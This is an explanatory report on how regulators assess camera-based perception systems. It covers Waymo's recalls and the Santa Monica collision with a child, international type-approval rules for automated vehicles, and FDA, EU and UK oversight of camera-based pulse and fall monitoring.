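The DMV could act quickly because it controls Waymo's permit. It only needed to show that the cars kept entering construction zones, without explaining why. NHTSA's process depends more on identifying a defect, which takes longer when the company isn't sure of the cause.

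At least 15 of the 24 incidents in the two freeway recalls took place on three dates. A badly marked closure might confuse a few human drivers, but cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake one after another. The risk to a road crew can therefore be high on a particular night even if such errors are very rare per mile.

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally remember the officer's last signal during such an interruption, so the car may have failed like a tracker that drops a hidden object too soon. The article does not describe what the software did after it lost sight of the officer.

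### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five queued cars and crossed the road quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with the area near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

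The Waymo car braked before it hit the child, so it probably detected her, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not give the time of detection. In the evaluation it opened with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is instead examining whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

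Cameras and lidar cannot detect a child hidden behind an SUV, so a car's speed affects whether it can stop in time. Suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. The car would hit the child at about 18 km/h if it had been travelling at 27 km/h, but would stop in less than 4 metres from 16 km/h. Even a system with perfect detection could therefore hit a child if it did not slow down for the possibility that a row of stopped cars outside a school was hiding one.

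NHTSA opened its evaluation on 28 January. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. News coverage in late November 2026 reported no outcome from either agency.

### Approval before sale

Under type approval, regulators examine a system before release, but they do not necessarily measure how well its vision works. They can set a perception test, audit the manufacturer's safety case, or require a certain level of overall safety. Most rules for automated vehicles now combine an audit with driving tests.

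| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Tests involving perception | Audit of safety evidence | Overall standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Minimum detection range | Yes | No unreasonable risk |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Could take effect in 2027 at the earliest | Track and road tests, with no fixed detection range | Yes | A competent and careful human driver |
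| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Track and road tests | Yes | Manufacturer sets a target, with an indicative figure |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full start planned for late 2027 | None in the Act itself | Details left to later rules | Careful and competent human drivers |
| China | Approval of individual models; mandatory standards planned for 2027 | Track and road tests | Yes | Set through approvals and draft standards |

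Regulation 157 comes closest to testing a car's perception directly. It covers cars that drive themselves in one lane of a motorway, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer declares how far ahead the car can detect other road users, and a testing body checks the claim. The range must be at least 46 metres at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. This leaves some margin, because a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 36 and 129 metres to stop from those speeds. The manufacturer must also explain how the system responds when weather shortens its range, the problem at issue in the Tesla inquiry.

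The newer UN regulation would cover many more kinds of automated vehicle. A UN working party finished the draft in January 2026 for a vote by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations that June. Because the systems covered can use different roads and sensors, the draft relies mainly on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, backed by tests and by monitoring after release. The working party prepared a parallel text for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States.

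EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis and shuttles. As adopted, it allows a manufacturer to register only 1,500 passenger cars of each type a year. It suggests a target of no more than one death in 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death in 500 million kilometres (310 million miles), or less than a third of the current US death rate per mile. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to prove that a vehicle meets the target. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so the authority has to judge the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe.

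Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026, before the full system takes effect.

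China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, each for a narrow operational design domain. One could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The ministry has also drafted mandatory standards for driver assistance and automated driving. The driver-assistance draft matters more in the short term because far more cars have such systems.

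Type approval might not have prevented Waymo's school-bus violations. The error came from an update to software that had already driven more than 100 million miles. An authority could have required Waymo to submit the update for review, but the auditors would have had to realise that better predictions of other drivers' intentions might affect how a car waits for a bus, which Waymo's own engineers apparently did not. Review would also delay good updates, including the one that corrected this error, which Waymo began to install six days after deciding to release it.

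### What the NTSB asked of NHTSA

In its March 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB made new recommendations to NHTSA and criticised three gaps in federal oversight of driver assistance. There are no federal rules for what data a car must record, no performance requirements for driver-monitoring cameras, and no design guidelines for driver-assistance systems. The NTSB called the need for driver-monitoring requirements urgent. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking.

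These gaps concern the driver and the investigators more than the car's perception of the road, but recording rules would help with perception too. The recorder in the San Antonio crash saved nothing. If every car had to store its detections from the last few seconds before a crash, investigators could begin to tell whether a car failed to detect a hazard or detected it and failed to respond.

The NTSB also pointed to FMVSS 127, a recent federal standard that covers crashes of this type by requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars. NHTSA issued it in 2024 and gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must brake for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. Both Fords were travelling faster than 62 mph, but a car that passes would have to respond to stationary vehicles much better than the Fords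 did.

### Should automated vehicles have to pass a vision test?

Human drivers generally have to pass an eyesight test. In Britain, a learner must read a number plate from 20 metres away. An equivalent for automated vehicles would check that a car can detect certain objects, such as a child in dark clothing at night, from far enough away to stop.

The main argument for a public test is that nobody outside the companies currently knows how well these cars detect people and objects. Crash reports don't measure this, and a company's average can hide poor results at night or in detecting children. A public test would let regulators compare vehicles before anyone got hurt. Regulation 157 and the emergency-braking standard show that such tests are practical, at least for a few objects and conditions.

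A test of affordable size could reject only poor systems, though. Suppose a car must detect a child-sized dummy in 30 night-time runs without a miss:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |

The test would exclude nearly all cars with the first miss rate. It could hardly distinguish the second rate from the third, although the second is ten times as dangerous. Companies might also train their systems on the test dummies. Regulators could make that harder by changing the clothing, postures and lighting without notice, but then two companies would not face exactly the same test.

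It is unclear what regulators should measure. An end-to-end system may have no list of detected objects for an inspector to read, so the test would have to measure whether the car brakes. That would mix perception with planning, but it would treat all sensors equally, whereas a test of the cameras alone could fail a car whose lidar reliably detects a child. A new version of the software might also detect objects less reliably than the last, so regulators would have to repeat the test after major updates or accept the company's word that nothing important had changed.

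A minimum test seems worthwhile despite these limits, because a car that can't detect a child-sized dummy at night should not be driving itself at night. Such a test would not have prevented the school bus failures, because Waymo's cars had already stopped for the buses. It might have caught the missed closure signs in Phoenix if it had included a closed freeway ramp.

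## How do medical regulators assess camera-based monitoring?

Medical regulators first look at what a manufacturer claims a product is for, because that decides whether they review it. A camera app that shows joggers their pulse generally needs no approval in the United States. If its maker sells the same app to monitor hospital patients, the FDA treats it as a medical device and requires clinical data before sale.

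### Wellness product, nurse-call aid or medical device?

In US law, a medical device is mainly a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intended use from a product's labels, advertising, screens and functions, so the same camera can have several legal statuses.

| Use of the camera | Likely US status |
|---|---|
| Shows users their pulse during exercise | Wellness product, no FDA review |
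| Lets staff watch a room by video | Probably not a medical device if the maker makes no medical claims |
| Alerts staff when a patient falls or leaves the bed | Depends on the maker's claims |
| Estimates a patient's risk of falling from video | Probably a medical device |
| Spot-checks a patient's pulse or breathing | Medical device |

The first row follows from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January. The agency does not intend to check whether low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle meet the rules for medical devices. The new version applies this policy to optical sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure. This somewhat widens the range of products that qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026).

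A wellness product can show values, trends and personal baselines, and it can suggest seeing a health professional as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. It loses wellness status if it claims clinical accuracy or prompts a specific medical action. An app that shows a heart rate of 130 bpm after a run can therefore stay outside FDA review, but one that tells the user to take a heart drug at 130 bpm can't, even if both make the same errors. The FDA notes that wellness status does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

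It is unclear whether phone apps that measure pulse from the face count as wellness products. The guidance lists a portable pulse monitor for exercise and hiking as an example of a wellness product. But it also recommends that makers consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate camera-based pulse software. The law firm Covington also finds new ambiguities in the policy (*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products*, 2026).

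Fall alerts are harder to classify because the guidance does not mention falls, and the wellness purposes it lists, such as fitness, sleep and stress management, fit a hospital alarm poorly. The closest established category is the bed-patient monitor, a battery-powered device under the mattress that sounds an alarm when a patient tries to get up. The FDA puts it in class I, the lowest of three risk classes, and does not review it before sale. That definition does not describe a camera, so the status of a camera that raises the same alarm is less certain.

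Software that predicts falls is more likely to need review. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device law, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the exemption generally does not cover software that relies on image analysis, near-continuous measurements or real-time predictions. A platform that uses live video to change a patient's risk rating from green to red relies on all three.

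### The US rule for pulse and breathing cameras

Oxehealth applied to the FDA in March 2020 with the first product of this type. Because there was no earlier device to compare it to, US law automatically put it in class III, the highest-risk class. The company used the De Novo route, which lets the FDA move a new type of device to a lower class and write rules for it. A year later, the agency put the software in class II. It published the rule, 21 CFR 870.2785, in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Software for Optical Camera-Based Measurement* (2023).

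The rule covers software that estimates pulse or breathing from video and does not direct treatment by itself. Each requirement guards against some of the ways a ward can differ from the conditions in which engineers developed the software.

| Requirement | What it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Changes that engineers foresee, such as a patient turning away | Changes nobody thought of |
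| Camera specifications and tests | A camera too noisy or slow for the software | Dirt, wear or a moved camera after installation |
| Clinical data representative of the intended users | Effects of age, body size or skin tone, if the study is large enough | Small groups, and hospitals with different patients |
| Comparison with a contact device | Wrong readings that look normal | Errors in conditions outside the study |
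| Usability test | Staff who misread the display | Habits that develop over months, such as fewer checks |
| Labelling of conditions that impair accuracy | Known problems, such as movement or certain clothing | Patients whose problem staff don't know about |

The clinical requirement mainly addresses covariate shift, because it calls for a study that covers the range of image quality the software will meet in use. It does less to address label shift. As with fall alerts, a larger share of fast-pulse readings will be wrong on a ward where fast pulses are rare, but the study's accuracy figures won't show this.

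Labelling can partly address concept shift by narrowing what the product claims to measure. The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, distinguishes pulse from heart rate and chest movement from respiration. A heartbeat may be too weak to produce a pulse in the skin, and a chest can move without drawing in air. In either case, a nurse can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

The rule sets no maximum error and no minimum share of attempts that must produce a reading. It also lets manufacturers exclude people from a study if they describe and justify the exclusion. Oxehealth's study had no patients with a raised pulse and was too small to show statistically that the device was accurate in each subgroup, though the FDA looked at the subgroup results.

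The usability test was even smaller, with ten people using the software for 30 minutes on someone imitating a patient's behaviour. Eight could train themselves with the manual, and two had no training. The test checked whether they could confirm they were measuring the patient and tell a current reading from an old one. If one nurse in ten would make a particular mistake, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that nobody in a group of ten would make it.

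The FDA judged the probability of harm from false results minimal and saw the greatest benefit where contact is risky, as in isolation rooms and psychiatric wards. It authorised the product only for single rooms in places that already require periodic checks by trained staff, and not as the sole method of checking a patient. Critics of Oxevision in Britain say that staff let such checks lapse. A ten-person usability test could not have shown whether staff would do this, and the FDA regulates the manufacturer but not how many nurses work on a ward.

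### Clearance by equivalence

Later products can take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use, is as safe and effective, and uses no new technology that raises different safety questions. Oxehealth's original product can serve as the comparison. According to the FDA's *TPLC*, a page that collects the agency's records on this type of software, seven manufacturers have received 12 such clearances. Some of the products, such as PanopticAI's app, run on phones.

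A product that is equivalent to an existing device must still comply with 21 CFR 870.2785, including its clinical requirement. But a maker that changes only part of a device may not need a new clinical study. On 2 February, the FDA (2026) cleared a version of Oxehealth Vital Signs that runs on the Ubuntu operating system instead of CentOS. The company's three-page public summary lists the safety standards the company applied and mentions security testing, but reports no new clinical study.

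That was probably reasonable, because the purpose of the change was to keep the system secure, and filming another 60 patients would be a poor way to look for a software fault. A better test would be to run the same recorded videos on both operating systems and check that the readings match. The public summary does not include such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether Oxehealth made one.

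The general case for equivalence is similar. Equivalence lets reviewers concentrate on what is new, gets security fixes and improvements to patients sooner, and spares patients from studies that would add little evidence.

The case against this approach is that small losses in accuracy can add up, since makers can compare each device with the previous one instead of the original. If five successive versions each had a 10% larger error than the one before, the original pulse error of 1.81 bpm would grow to 2.9 bpm, though no single step would look alarming. Gaps in the original evidence can also persist. If the first study included nobody with a fast pulse, a later version that relies on that study has no evidence for such patients either.

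In 2011, a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the 510(k) process did not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. The clinical data required for camera software address part of that criticism, but only if makers collect new data when they change the algorithm, the camera or the patient group. Oxehealth ran a new study of 30 people for the version cleared in 2025.

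### Updates agreed in advance

Normally, a manufacturer must decide whether each change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If so, the manufacturer applies for a new clearance. Otherwise, it still has to review, approve and document the change internally. Retraining a model usually raises this question because it can alter any reading.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes to a device before the maker carries them out. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and in its guidance the FDA asks for a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The maker then doesn't need a new application to release a change that follows the plan.

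Suppose a company plans to retrain its pulse software with more videos of people with dark skin. Its plan might require a test on 300 new patients, with an average error below 3 bpm in every skin-tone group and no fall in the share of attempts that give a reading. The company can release the retrained model only if it meets all of those limits; otherwise, the old model stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as extending use to children or to continuous monitoring, would need a separate review.

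Such a plan can only test for problems that the manufacturer anticipates. The company in this example might improve readings for dark skin while making them worse for patients with tremors, whom the test doesn't cover. Similarly, Waymo's August 2025 update unexpectedly led cars to pass stopped school buses.

### Monitoring after release

US manufacturers must report to the FDA if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE, but warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a device fails.

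For a pulse camera, even a very short list of reports would be weak evidence of safety. If a nurse doubts a reading and takes the pulse by hand, no one is hurt and there may be nothing to report. If the nurse believes a wrong reading and the patient deteriorates, staff may blame the illness. The following figures are invented, but they show how many errors could go unreported in a year:

- 1,000 rooms with 10 readings a day produce 3.65 million readings.
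- If one reading in 1,000 is badly wrong, there are 3,650 bad readings.
- If 1% of those delay treatment and cause serious harm, about 37 patients suffer.
- If staff connect one case in ten to the camera, the FDA receives about four reports.

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce these reporting rules for wellness products, so errors in a fitness app may never reach the database.

More active monitoring would compare some camera readings with contact measurements throughout a product's life. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle, which encourages makers to plan for changes in performance after release. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Even final guidance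 would not bind manufacturers. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on monitoring generative AI devices after release, but software that only estimates a pulse from video is not generative.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also classifies software by its intended purpose. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. A camera for spot checks of stable patients would probably be in class IIa and one for intensive care in class IIb. For both classes, the manufacturer must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer must also collect clinical evidence, keep monitoring the product and report serious incidents.

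Fall prevention is again a borderline case. The regulation's definition of a medical device includes preventing disease but not preventing injuries, for which it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Its maker will have to show, among other things, that the training and test data are sufficiently representative, that the system keeps logs and that people can oversee it. Software that measures pulse using only fixed signal processing may not count as AI under the Act.

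These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and postponed them. The European Parliament's research service, in EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| High-risk AI | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
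| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards that makers could follow to comply. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The 2028 date may matter less if the EU changes which law applies to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules, partly to reduce costs and delays, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The revision would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, and the device rules would become the main framework.

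Health Action International objects in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that such devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, also wants to keep the present arrangement and notes that the AI Act already lets makers simplify overlapping requirements. The industry group MedTech Europe sees the revision as the way to resolve concerns about parallel rules that the AI Omnibus left in place.

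For a pulse camera, the effect would depend on how much of the AI Act the device rules incorporated. Device law already requires clinical evidence, but the AI Act is more specific about training data, which can under-represent dark skin or irregular pulses. Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

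### Britain

Great Britain has its own device regulations, derived from older EU directives, and accepts many products that have passed EU assessment. A product that monitors a vital function such as pulse needs an outside assessment, but some other patient software falls in class I, where makers declare compliance themselves. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, although British companies must follow it for products they sell in the EU.

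Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use in Great Britain. They must collect and analyse performance data and generally report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days. This monitoring can reveal that a camera gives wrong readings, but it is less likely to reveal that a ward has cut its in-person checks because its camera is accurate. The hospital and the Care Quality Commission are responsible for overseeing those checks.

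### Medical and vehicle rules compared

The FDA reviewed a clinical study of one narrow use of Oxehealth's product before the company could sell it. Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to put its driverless cars on the road, and the agency dealt with the school-bus failures after they happened.

| | Camera-based pulse software | US automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review before use | Clinical data and usability test | None of how well the system detects its surroundings |
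| Limits of use | Part of the FDA's authorisation | Set by the company, sometimes with state restrictions |
| Software updates | New clearance or an agreed plan for significant changes | No prior federal approval |
| Reports after release | Suspected serious harm, and malfunctions that could cause it | Certain crashes, whatever their cause |

A study as small as Oxehealth's could not show that a driverless car is safe. By the 3/n rule, sixty pedestrian encounters without a miss would show only that the miss rate was probably below 5%, and a car that missed one pedestrian in 20 would be dangerous. A small study is more useful for a spot-check camera because staff can repeat a doubtful reading and should be checking the patient anyway.

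Medical regulators could, however, adopt an approach to reporting like that of the vehicle regulator, NHTSA, whose crash reporting rules apply whether or not anyone suspects the software. A similar rule for pulse cameras would require makers to report every large disagreement between the camera and a routine contact measurement, even if the patient was not harmed.
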